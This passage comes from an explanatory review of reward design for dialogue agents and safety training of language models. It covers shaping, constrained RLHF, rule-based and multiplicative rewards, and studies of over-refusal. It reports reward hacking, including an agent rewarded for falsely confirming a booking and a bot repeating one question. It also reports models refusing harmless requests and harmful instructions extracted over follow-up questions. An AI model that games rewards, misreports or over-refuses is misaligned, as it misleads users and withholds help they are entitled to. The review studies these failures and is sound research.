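In the simulated trials, speech recognition garbled about 15% of the meaning of what users said. Su and colleagues tested each system after every 50 of the first 1,000 training conversations and averaged the results over ten separately trained policies. The agent with the network learned fastest, followed by one with a hand-made potential like Ferreira and Lefèvre's, then one with the base reward alone.

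They then trained agents from scratch with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They trained three agents with the network and three without, for 400 conversations each. The agents with the network again improved faster early in training, so fewer people had to sit through bad conversations, although three policies per system is a small sample. Su and colleagues did not claim a better final policy, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one. Su and colleagues also acknowledged that a team with a simulator could have trained the agent on it before using it with real users.

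Few developers now face this problem in the same form, because they can start reinforcement learning with a language model that can already hold a conversation, rather than with a random policy. If training still needs an estimate of how a conversation is going, PPO's critic provides it. GRPO doesn't need that estimate because it compares several conversations about the same task.

### Learning from human conversations

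Wang and colleagues used recorded human conversations to shape both the reward and the policy. For the reward, they gave each state-action pair a potential between 0 and 1, based on how closely it resembled something a person had done. They trained agents on simulated users who wanted movie tickets, a restaurant table or a taxi, then extended the movie task to include taking payment. The table gives success rates in simulation.

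| Agent | Movie tickets | Restaurant | Taxi | Movie tickets with payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 82% | 51% | 84% | 66% |
| Reward shaping only | 80% | 57% | 85% | 65% |
| Policy shaping only | 82% | 57% | 88% | 67% |
| Both | 82% | 57% | 87% | 70% |

The gains in success were modest, and policy shaping alone achieved most of them. Efficiency improved more. In the movie task, the agent needed 21 turns on average with both kinds of shaping, compared with 37 without shaping. The agent also learned this task much faster with policy shaping alone. After 20 rounds of training, its success rate was close to 60%, compared with about 20% for the best competing method.

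Wang and colleagues also tested partly trained agents on people, with 50 conversations per agent. In the movie task, the agent without shaping succeeded 56% of the time and the agent with both kinds of shaping 74%. When payment was added to the task, they succeeded 26% and 62% of the time. These gaps are larger than those in the table because they reflect how much each agent had learned by that stage of training. A competing method that also learned from the recordings reached 72% in the movie task, one fewer success in 50 conversations than the combined agent.

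The published settings do not quite satisfy the invariance theorem. Wang and colleagues discounted rewards at 0.9 but used γ = 1 in the shaping term, so the added rewards no longer cancel, and the remainder slightly favours behaviour that resembles the recordings. It can't exceed about 1 point, because the potential never exceeds 1, while the reward for success is 140 points on the last turn. The mismatch probably did little harm here, but it could matter with a larger potential.

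In earlier work at Google Research, Shah, Hakkani-Tür and Heck found that a dialogue manager learned new interactions faster when users' comments on individual actions changed the policy directly than when they served as rewards. Supervised training has since largely taken over the role of changing the policy directly. Developers now usually train a language model to imitate good conversations, then apply reinforcement learning to it.

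### "Safe" as no worse than before

Some researchers dispensed with users during training altogether. Ramachandran, Hashimoto and Xiong (2021), in *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue*, worked only from MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 written conversations in which one person played a tourist and another a clerk at an information centre. Their method, CASPI, learns a reward for each turn by comparing pairs of conversations. They trained ten small models on different parts of the data and let each one, while still learning, write the clerk's side of conversations it had not seen. An automatic measure of task success and fluency scored the results. A network then assigned every turn a reward between 0 and 1, so that for any two conversations with total rewards R₁ and R₂, the share

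R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

came close to the first conversation's share of the two automatic scores. If the scores are 60 and 40, for example, the totals should be in the ratio 6 to 4.

The final model imitates the human clerks but gives more weight to turns with a high reward. In one example, the turn that made the booking received the highest reward, and a closing pleasantry received about a tenth as much. Ordinary imitation would weight both turns equally, and much of the training would go to pleasantries because they occur in almost every conversation.

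"Safe" in the method's name refers to performance, not harm. With high probability, the new policy's expected return must be no more than a small margin below that of the policy that produced the recordings. To this end, the method limits how far the new policy can move from the old one.

The published version, *[CASPI] Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented Dialogue* (2022), compares the same systems with and without the method. The method raised the success rate of one existing system from 74.9% to 85.6%, and of a smaller one from 60.5% to 76.1%. Success means that the system's replies contained everything the user had asked for. The 2021 version reached 87.3% on an easier form of the test, in which the system receives a correct record of what the user wants. The user's side of each test conversation is a recording, so it doesn't change in response to a bad reply.

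Ramachandran and colleagues also found reward hacking when they trained agents on little data. Some agents became "greedy" and booked a taxi before getting the user's destination. Others became "cautious" and filled their replies with facts nobody had requested, any of which might count towards success. LAVA, an older system that used the success rate directly as its reward, succeeded in 81.8% of the tests but did poorly when ten people rated how well its replies suited the conversation. To correct for this kind of gap, Ramachandran and colleagues had a person compare replies in 40 conversations and mixed these judgements into the reward training. Ratings for appropriateness and fluency both rose in a test with three raters and 24 conversations.

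Later work made the rewards finer still. Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding What Matters*, rewarded a language model while it was still writing, according to how many of the user's requirements it had recorded correctly so far. If m of n requirements are correct, the reward is

(m/n) · exp(−α(n − m)/n)

With α = 1, the reward is 0.30 for two out of four and 1 for all four. A similar formula covers the information the user asked for. Their larger model succeeded in 92.4% of the MultiWOZ tests, versus 88.0% for the best earlier system compared. The reward and the test use almost the same criteria, and the systems are built on different language models, so the figure doesn't measure how much the finer reward contributed.

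### Turn-level rewards for language-model agents

More recent studies mostly use the τ-bench family of benchmarks, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent has to help using tools such as a flight database. At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct result. This check catches the false confirmation in the booking example, because an agent that only claims to have made a booking leaves the database unchanged. But it gives only one score per conversation, so several groups have tried adding rewards for individual turns.

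Rewards that seem reasonable can make the agent worse. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained an airline agent of about 30 billion parameters. They first gave 1 point for a tool call that the task required, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for other changes to the database. The agent's success rate fell from 58% before reinforcement learning to 54%, compared with 68% when they rewarded only the outcome. They attribute about 70% of the 14-point gap to a lower learning rate, which leaves roughly 4 points for the rewards and other causes.

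They then checked how often each kind of turn occurred in successful and failed conversations. Look-ups were equally common in both, so they cut the reward for look-ups to zero. Database changes that the task did not require were slightly more common in failures, so they penalized those changes instead of rewarding them. The recalibrated agent succeeded in 69.5% of its tests, 11.5 percentage points above the starting model. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning on the outcome. The turn-level rewards added 1.5 percentage points, or three conversations out of 200.

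A simpler design also failed to help. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), the language model that played the user or the tools also scored each turn. An agent trained on these scores reached 33.0 on multi-turn tasks, compared with 35.6 for one trained on a single score for the whole conversation.

The largest gain in a matched comparison comes from *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which returns to Ferreira and Lefèvre's idea of using the user's reactions as a reward. The language model that plays the customer writes each message together with a private label for what it is doing. The label counts as +1 if the customer confirms something, provides requested information or ends the conversation satisfied, 0 if the reply is vague, and −1 if the customer asks for clarification, challenges a proposal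 or changes their mind. For each turn, the algorithm compares this value with those from other attempts at the same task and adds the result, at half weight, to the advantage from the final outcome.

Across nine test domains and three training runs, an 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 40.6% success, compared with 34.7% for an otherwise identical agent trained on outcomes alone. For a 14-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 52.7% and 42.5%. Most of the improvement came from the two telecom domains. In one of them, the larger agent's success rose from 26% to 84%, although neither agent was trained on telecom tasks during reinforcement learning. Across the other seven domains, the larger agent gained about 0.4 points and the smaller one about 2.7. Randomly reversing the labels removed the smaller agent's telecom gain, which shows that the reactions carried useful information.

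Zhao and colleagues state that the added term is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. They cap its weight to limit reward hacking. In the booking example, the agent could be rewarded for lying. A customer who believes a false confirmation will accept it and end the conversation, which earns +1, while an honest "there are no tables at seven" may lead the customer to challenge the agent or change the request, which earns −1. The database check penalises the lie, but the penalty outweighs the customer's reactions only if the check has a large enough weight in training.

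### Less swearing in open-ended chat

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) were, to their knowledge, the first to use reinforcement learning to reduce toxicity in an open-domain chatbot, which has no set task and no database to check. They started with a small model trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations. They used a classifier trained on 160,000 labelled online comments to estimate the probability that a reply was toxic, and subtracted that probability from the model's reward. Other rewards encouraged cheerful replies, questions and similarity to the user's message, and discouraged repetition.

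The method is hierarchical because it adjusts two decisions. An upper part of the model picks a list of numbers that represents the whole reply, and a lower part turns that list into words. The upper part can learn from rewards that depend on the entire reply and are hard to trace to single words, such as the one that discourages repetition. The model trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself in conversations of seven messages, because longer ones tended to wander off topic.

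Saleh and colleagues measured the effect by counting swear words in replies to 10,000 test messages. The original model swore in 1.5% of its replies, and training against toxicity cut that rate by more than two-thirds. The count doesn't depend on the classifier's scores, but it misses insults and threats that contain no swear words. It is also a poor measure of reply quality. In one sample conversation, the trained bot answered "you're so stupid" with "you're cute".

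One hundred Mechanical Turk workers chatted with the bots and rated them from 1 to 7 for quality, fluency, diversity and relevance. The original model's ratings totaled 14.27. With all five rewards, the hierarchical version scored 14.49 and a version that adjusted only the choice of words scored 13.84. The hierarchical bot therefore became less toxic with no visible drop in overall ratings, though its replies were slightly less varied. In a separate round, bots trained only against toxicity scored 12.82 and 11.98. The two rounds are only roughly comparable, but the scores suggest that a toxicity penalty alone does not make a chatbot pleasant.

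When Saleh and colleagues rewarded only questions, the version that adjusted single words learned to hack the reward by asking one question over and over, and its total score fell to 9.80. The hierarchical version scored 14.14 with the same reward, so reward hacking depends on the training method as well as the reward.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, were concerned that a bot learning from live users might learn abusive language, so they put more than 40 already trained chatbots online and collected about 45,000 pairs of user messages and bot replies. They removed profanity and trained new bots only on this filtered data. To choose rewards, they computed about 30 features of the conversations and kept those, such as positive sentiment and laughter from the user, that were higher in replies users had upvoted. They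 also used a KL penalty, without which the bots produced only garbled questions such as "where did you say to me?"

Eighty paid workers then chatted with the bots. The trained bots drew more laughter and positive sentiment than the original model, as intended, but the workers rated them lower. On five scales with a combined maximum of 35, the original model scored 16.0 and the two bots with the KL penalty scored 12.2 and 11.3, a difference well outside the margin of error. Diversity fell the most because the bots kept returning to the few topics that had earned high rewards in the recordings. Among the bots trained on a single reward, the one trained to avoid repetition scored highest, at 15.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from the original.

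These ratings show that conversation quality fell as the proxy reward rose, even though Jaques and colleagues had chosen the rewards by checking them against users' votes. They conclude that their rewards do not capture what makes a good conversation, but argue that lower ratings may be acceptable in some applications in return for polite and appropriate language. It is unclear whether this training made the bots safer, because none of the five scales covered offensive replies. Current work on language models replaces the toxicity classifier with a judge that can consider the user's request and also label refusals.

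### What simulated users and paid panels can miss

A simulated user can react only in ways it was programmed or trained to. Older simulators did not model feeling rushed or regretting a choice. If the booking agent falsely claims that only one table is left, such a simulator can only accept or decline the offer, and the base reward counts acceptance as success. Training with this simulator could therefore teach the agent to pressure users without any sign of a problem in the results.

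Language models make more flexible simulated users, and *MIMESIS* (2026) trains one specifically for the role. But simulated customers usually know their whole task from the start and can explain it when asked, unlike many real customers. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tried to address this by passing less of the user's reply to the agent during training. This served users who gave little information no better than ordinary training did. One reason may be that it removed information that the reward depended on, so the agent sometimes failed even when it had acted well.

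It also helps to test with a different simulated user from the one used in training, as Modecrua and colleagues did, since an agent may learn the quirks of one simulator. The problem remains if all the simulators share unrealistic behavior, such as being more patient than people.

Recruited users react in ways that nobody programmed, but Ferreira and Lefèvre pointed out that they lose nothing when the system fails, and that this makes their judgments less reliable. For example, a worker paid to find a cheap Italian restaurant will not eat there, so a failed booking does not affect them.

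Small panels also often miss rare harm. If 50 conversations pass without a harmful reply, the true rate could still be as high as 6% of conversations. Swearing in Saleh and colleagues' study is an example. In a chat with five replies, a bot that swears in 1.5% of its replies will swear at least once about 7% of the time, and one that swears in 0.5% will do so about 2.5% of the time. A panel would need roughly 300 conversations with each bot to distinguish the two reliably. Most raters would never see the behaviour the penalty was meant to remove, so their ratings mainly measure the penalty's side effects.

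## Training experiments on single replies: harmfulness, refusal and helpfulness

A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so a reward for safety has to be combined with a reward for usefulness. Researchers have studied how to combine them mostly by testing single replies. These tests are practical to run on thousands of prompts, many written to provoke harm, so behaviour that a panel of 100 paid workers would hardly ever see becomes common enough to count.

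### Four ways to combine two scores

Suppose a user asks how thieves get into locked cars. The model could give step-by-step instructions, give an overview of common methods with advice on prevention, or say "I can't help with that." Each reply has a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1. The table shows how each rule ranks the three replies.

| | Instructions | Overview | Refusal |
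|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness h | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Safety s | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | **0.92** | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | 1.00 | **1.50** | 1.10 |
| Weighted sum, w = 6 | 1.50 | 6.00 | **6.10** |
| Product | 0.09 | **0.54** | 0.10 |
| Gate (s must be at least 0.5) | 0 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Constraint, λ = 0.30 | **0.63** | 0.57 | 0.10 |
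| Constraint, λ = 0.48 | 0.47 | **0.55** | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is the simplest rule:

r = h + w·s

The overview scores highest for any weight w between 0.375 and 5. The model gives instructions when w is below that range and refuses when w is above it, as the booking agent did when its penalty was too light or too heavy.

The product, r = h·s, needs no weight. A reply with a safety score of 0 gets a reward of 0, however useful it is. A gate is all-or-nothing, giving a reward of h if the reply passes a safety check and 0 if it fails. The product can still give an unsafe reply a higher reward than a refusal. If the judge gave the instructions a safety score of 0.2 instead of 0.1, their reward would be 0.18, more than the refusal's. This matters for requests that have no safe and useful answer, where the model can only comply or refuse.

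With the minimum, r = min(h, s), the reward equals the lower of the helpfulness and safety scores. The refusal is perfectly safe, so its reward is its helpfulness score, and the model can increase that reward only by making the refusal more helpful.

A constraint replaces the weight with a limit on harm:

maximise average h, subject to average c ≤ d

Here c is a cost, in this example 1 − s, and d is the limit. During training the model receives h − λc, and the algorithm raises the multiplier λ while harm exceeds the limit and lowers it afterwards. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which applies the method to models that also process images, uses an update of this form:

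ln λ_new = ln λ + α·λ·(C − d)

where C is a recent average of the cost and α sets the step size. Take d = 0.2, α = 1 and a starting λ of 0.30. The instructions win at first, so the average cost is 0.9, and λ rises to 0.37 and then to 0.48. At that point the overview overtakes the instructions. Its cost of 0.1 is below the limit, so λ starts to fall again.

At any given moment, the constraint ranks replies the same way a weighted sum with w = λ would. The designer still has to decide how much harm to accept, and the best policy causes as much harm as that limit allows. With d = 0.2, the most helpful policy gives the instructions to one user in eight and the overview to the rest. With d = 0.05, even the overview is too harmful to give every time, so the policy refuses half the users.

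### A multiplier instead of a fixed weight

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained an assistant on human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, and reported that the two aims often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two aims when collecting preferences. Paid workers ranked replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also labelled each reply safe or harmful. For a question about becoming a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer would rank higher for helpfulness and a refusal would rank higher for harmlessness. The workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

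Limiting harm requires a score with a meaningful zero, which an ordinary reward model lacks. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model on the safe and harmful labels as well as the rankings, so that σ(C) estimates the probability that a reply with cost C is harmful. A cost of 0 means an estimated 50% chance that the reply is harmful. Ideally every reply would have a cost below zero, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they constrained the average cost.

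"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, in three rounds. From the second round on, the training prompts included some that researchers had written to get past the model's defences. The share of harmful replies to the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original.

Each round brought new data as well as more training, so these figures do not show how much the moving multiplier contributed. Dai and colleagues tested this more directly by training models with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, an approach they call "reward shaping". Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved the model less than the moving multiplier did, with GPT-4 as the judge. In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight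 should come close, since the multiplier itself tends to settle around some value, but using the multiplier avoids having to search for that weight.

Later work handles the constraint in several ways. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors. One replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and the other, SafeDPO, solves the constrained problem by supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

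### Written rules in a weighted sum

OpenAI took a different route to a usable weighted sum. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started with a reward model trained only on helpfulness and added points for following written rules:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Most of the features φ are a grading language model's estimates of the probability that the reply fits a simple description, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". Which descriptions count in the reply's favour depends on the request. The model should briefly decline to give criminal advice, respond with empathy to someone who talks about self-harm, and answer a harmless question that only sounds dangerous.

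A program then fits the weights so that, as far as possible, each better reply scores at least 1 point higher than each worse one. If the helpfulness model scores dangerous instructions at 3 and a polite refusal at 1, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 3 points. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the resulting models generally refused more harmless requests, although some were safer.

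Mu and colleagues' main comparison was with a model trained on human safety labels. The first version of that model refused every harmless request in the test set, and so had a perfect safety score. They traced the problem to the labelled examples. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a badly rated refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but that was enough to cause the problem.

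After they corrected the data, members of the team rated replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained with rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but it refused far less often. The difference in safety was similar on 790 unsafe requests from real chats, where an automatic grader found no disallowed content in 96.0% of replies from the model trained with rules and 99.8% from the one trained on human labels. The figure was 69.3% for the model trained only for helpfulness.

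How well this method works depends on the grading model. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%, and policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless requests. But a team can correct a faulty rule and retrain immediately, whereas a mistake in the instructions to human labellers may mean collecting the data again. In one experiment, when users were at risk of self-harm, some labellers preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries.

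### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as r = h·s, where h is the helpfulness score and s is 1 for a reply that follows the safety policy, 0 for a serious violation and something in between for a borderline case. Earlier models had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer in full or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, but refused when the same question sounded more like a request for instructions.

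The helpfulness score h also covers indirect help, such as explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. If h counted only direct help, a refusal could score 0 and receive the same reward as dangerous instructions, so training would not favor refusing. Counting indirect help also rewards the model for being as useful as it can when it cannot safely answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the new training was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious requests scored more than 1 point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of that gain comes from the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark by definition.

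Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%. The new model also received a third fewer "clearly unsafe" ratings. Because the two models were also trained on different supervised examples, the experiment supports the training method as a whole but does not show how much the product contributed.

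Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, made the safety half of the product adjustable. Their reward model reads a written policy along with the conversation, so a film company and a public prosecutor can use different rules without retraining it. To teach it degrees of severity, they had language models write stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, and trained the reward model to give a reply a lower safety score under the stricter version.

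Jiang and colleagues used the configurable reward to train a 7-billion-parameter model for five settings, and compared it with safety scores from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and from a general-purpose Llama model. With online reinforcement learning, the configurable reward produced safer and more helpful models than Llama Guard in all five settings. The general-purpose model's scores produced even safer but less helpful models. In the language-learning setting, for example, the model trained with the configurable reward scored 0.83 for safety and 4.7 for helpfulness, while the one trained with the general-purpose model's scores got 0.93 and 3.0. The configurable reward had the best combined score throughout, but that score is also based on multiplying safety by helpfulness, so it favours the balance the method was trained for. Jiang and colleagues did not test for reward hacking.

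### A second model that gives advice

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to work together, a method called WaltzRL. The conversation agent answers the user. The feedback agent reads the answer and writes reasoning, two true-or-false labels ("unsafe" and "over-refusing") and advice. If both labels are false, the user gets the answer unchanged. If either is true, the conversation agent sees only the advice and revises its answer once.

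The conversation agent earns 1 point if a judge finds its reply neither unsafe nor over-refusing, and 0 otherwise. When scores can only be 0 or 1, multiplying them gives the same result as taking the minimum. For the question about locked cars, only the overview would earn the point.

The feedback agent earns points for the improvement that its advice brings:

improvement = R(revised reply) − R(first reply)

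where R is the conversation agent's reward. The improvement is 1 if the advice turns a bad reply into a good one, −1 if it spoils a good reply, and 0 if it makes no difference. The full reward is

α · improvement · label + λ · label + γ · format

where "label" is 1 if both labels match the judge's and 0 otherwise, and "format" is 1 if a program can read the output. Here λ is just a fixed weight.

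Multiplying the improvement by "label" keeps the labels accurate. Suppose the first reply is a needless refusal, and the feedback agent wrongly labels it unsafe but gives good advice. The revised reply is fine, so the improvement is 1, but the wrong label reduces the reward to 0. When Zhang and colleagues removed the "label" factor, the advice still helped but the labels became less accurate. The labels decide whether the user gets the first answer or a revised one, so a feedback agent with poor labels would send good answers for revision and leave bad ones unchanged.

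Training had two stages. In the first, only the feedback agent learned, with the full reward. In the second, both agents learned together, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the separate label reward. Most first replies were good by then, so keeping that reward might have taught the feedback agent to approve everything.

In the second stage, the formula also never penalizes the feedback agent for false alarms. Advice can spoil a reply only if the reply was good to begin with, and the feedback agent gives advice on a good reply only when its labels are wrong, so the condition always cancels the −1. After that stage, the feedback agent gave advice on 43% of OR-Bench prompts, up from 30%, although the conversation agent had changed too. It gave advice on only 6.7% of ordinary requests, so the missing penalty seems to have done little damage.

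The table shows the results on two benchmarks. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests, and OR-Bench contains harmless requests that sound harmful.

| Method | Unsafe replies, WildJailbreak | Over-refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 45.3% |
| Original model with Llama Guard | 16.0% | 48.7% |
| Two agents, no training | 19.4% | 18.3% |
| One model trained on the 0-or-1 reward | 13.2% | 11.9% |
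| The same model with Llama Guard | 7.3% | 20.7% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 9.9% |

Most of the drop in over-refusal came from the simple 0-or-1 reward, which needs only one model. The second agent mainly improved safety, cutting the remaining unsafe replies by about two-thirds. Llama Guard also made the trained model safer, but it can only turn answers into refusals, so over-refusal rose.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the original model a standard instruction, such as to avoid refusing, based on the correct labels. The model still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench prompts. Specific advice seems to matter most when the model would otherwise treat a harmless request as harmful.

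WaltzRL runs both agents whenever someone uses the system, so the feedback agent has to read every reply and some replies have to be written twice. Zhang and colleagues consider the resulting delay comparable to that of a safety classifier. An attacker also has to get past both agents, so the 4.6% is a result for the pair, not for the conversation agent alone.

### Why safety training spreads to harmless requests

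The 0-or-1 reward reduces over-refusal by penalising it directly. Two studies from 2026 looked at why safety training causes over-refusal, using models that reason in writing before they answer.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, gave 1,000 harmful requests to four such models. The models' reasoning rarely covered how the harm might be done, and when it did, the answers tended to be harmful too. They concluded that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. They suspected that a model cannot easily tell a harmful request from a harmless one if it has never reasoned through the harmful reading. So for harmful requests they rewarded harmful reasoning, up to a cap, followed by a safe answer, and for harmless requests they rewarded helpfulness.

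Kim and Kumar's first version added the two rewards for harmful requests and applied the total to the whole text. The model learned to answer safely early in training. Harmful reasoning took longer to learn and kept increasing after the answers were almost as safe as they could get. It also spread to harmless requests, where answers became less helpful. Kim and Kumar attribute this to the KL penalty, which sets a shared limit on how far the model can move from its starting point on both kinds of request. A reward that keeps increasing after the other has levelled off can therefore have unintended effects on other behaviour.

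They solved the problem by rewarding the reasoning and the answer separately. For example, if one attempt scores 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.6 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 0.9, both total 0.9, so comparing the totals gives GRPO no training signal. When the reasoning and answer scores are compared separately, the first attempt gets an advantage of 1 for its reasoning and −1 for its answer, and the second gets −1 and 1. Training then reinforces the first attempt's reasoning and the second attempt's answer.

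The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. Training the same model only on the safety of its answers gave 0.892, and training it on the sum of the two rewards gave 0.910. The measure is the quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the squares, which favours models that do much better on one task than the other. A model that refuses everything would score 0.71, slightly more than one that achieves 70% on both. The gain is modest, and the model also produces reasoning that a company might not want users to see.

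Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, started from a different weakness. GRPO learns about safety only from groups that contain both safe and unsafe replies. If a reply is safe with probability p, a group of G replies is mixed with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each reply has probability p of being safe, the chance that a group of eight contains both safe and unsafe replies is 99% for p = 0.5 but only 15% for p = 0.02. The model therefore learns least from the requests it most often answers unsafely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, half the groups contained only unsafe replies. They added written examples of safe replies to harmful requests, which gave the model something to imitate when all its own attempts failed.

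This made an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model much safer, but it refused 14.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal. Before safety training it had refused 0.4%. Chen and colleagues then treated the two kinds of request differently. For harmful requests the reward was the safety score alone. For harmless ones it was

min(safety, average of safety, usefulness and honesty)

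A refusal that scores 1 for safety and honesty but 0.1 for usefulness gets a reward of 1 on a harmful request and 0.7 on a harmless one. This penalizes the refusal less than a plain minimum, which would give 0.1. The KL penalty applied only to harmless requests, so the model stayed close to its original behaviour on those but could change freely on harmful ones.

With both changes, over-refusal fell to 1.2%, or three of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. It was 6.6% with only the separate rewards and 7.8% with only the KL penalty on harmless requests, so each change contributed. Harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 38.4% to 2.0%, compared with 30.1% for ordinary GRPO and 7.4% for ThinkSafe, a supervised method that supplied the example replies. However, the method needs every training prompt to be labelled harmful or harmless, and ambiguous requests like the one about locked cars are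 the hardest to label.

In both studies, over-refusal is partly a side effect of training on harmful requests without doing enough to preserve the model's behaviour on harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts and rewarding the model for answering them helps, but the results also depend on how the algorithm applies the rewards and the KL penalty.

### A safety gate in counselling

In counselling, a refusal can itself be unsafe. In *MOCC-R1*, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 200 hours of recorded sessions to train a model to write a counsellor's next reply. A judge first decides whether the conversation calls for no special action, for questions about the client's safety or for immediate support. It then checks whether the reply provides what is needed without harmful content. A reply that fails this check gets no reward, whatever its other qualities, so the model gains nothing by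 turning away a client who mentions suicide.

Replies that pass earn a weighted sum of scores for format, similarity to the real counsellor's reply, variety and empathy. Zheng and colleagues also have the model state a plan before it replies. They score how well the plan fits the client and how well the reply carries it out, and use the lower score:

r = outcome · [0.5 + 0.5 · min(plan, execution)]

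If the outcome score is 0.6, the plan scores 1 and the execution 0.3, the reward is 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.39, where 0.65 is the average of the plan and execution scores. A good plan can't make up for a reply that doesn't follow it. With training on the outcome alone, 43% of replies had a mismatch somewhere between client, plan and reply. Adding the plan and execution scores reduced this to 12%.

The experiment provides little evidence about the gate's effect. Zheng and colleagues did not train a version without the gate, and every version of the model, including those with no reinforcement learning, passed the safety check at least 99.5% of the time. After supervised training, 0.35% of replies failed. At that rate, only about 1 in 70 groups of four contains a failure, so the gate almost never affects what the model learns. Testing the gate would require a model that fails more often, or many more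 conversations about suicide and self-harm.

### Repeated attempts, new prompts and follow-up questions

Most of these benchmarks report the average over one or a few replies per prompt. An unsafe rate of 4.6% could mean that 4.6% of the prompts always get an unsafe reply, or that every prompt gets one 4.6% of the time. In the second case, a user who tries the same prompt ten times has about a 38% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply. Automated attacks, which keep rewording a request, are closer to what a determined user would do, although they still start from a list of known harmful requests. Chen and colleagues ran four such attacks and found an average success rate of 1.3%, compared with about 12% for ordinary GRPO.

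Improvements can also be specific to the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained WaltzRL on prompts from the WildJailbreak and OR-Bench collections and tested it on other prompts from the same collections. They also tested it on Fortress, a benchmark on national security and public safety that they did not use in training. The safety gain carried over to Fortress, where unsafe replies fell from 40.4% to 6.2%. Over-refusals there hardly changed, from 6.0% to 5.4%, but there was less room for improvement.

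Tests of over-refusal usually count only refusals. Suppose a locksmith asks how to open a particular lock and gets general advice about home security. The reply passes because it is not a refusal, even though it does not help. A model trained to give safe partial answers may therefore look better on these tests than it does to its users. Yuan and colleagues' four-point scale can record that such a reply is unhelpful, but the grader sees only the prompt, which does not show that the user is a locksmith. The judges that label the replies may also make mistakes.

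The largest gap in these experiments is follow-up questions. Dai and colleagues name single-turn conversations as a limitation, and Chen and colleagues leave long interactions for future research. Yuan and colleagues describe how people misuse chatbots by starting with a legitimate-sounding question and then asking for materials, tools and quantities. After the overview of car theft, a user could ask which method works on older cars, then which tool it requires, then how long it takes. Each reply might pass a safety check when scored alone, even though together the replies give the instructions the reward was meant to prevent.

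## Training experiments on whole conversations: deception, safety and user modelling

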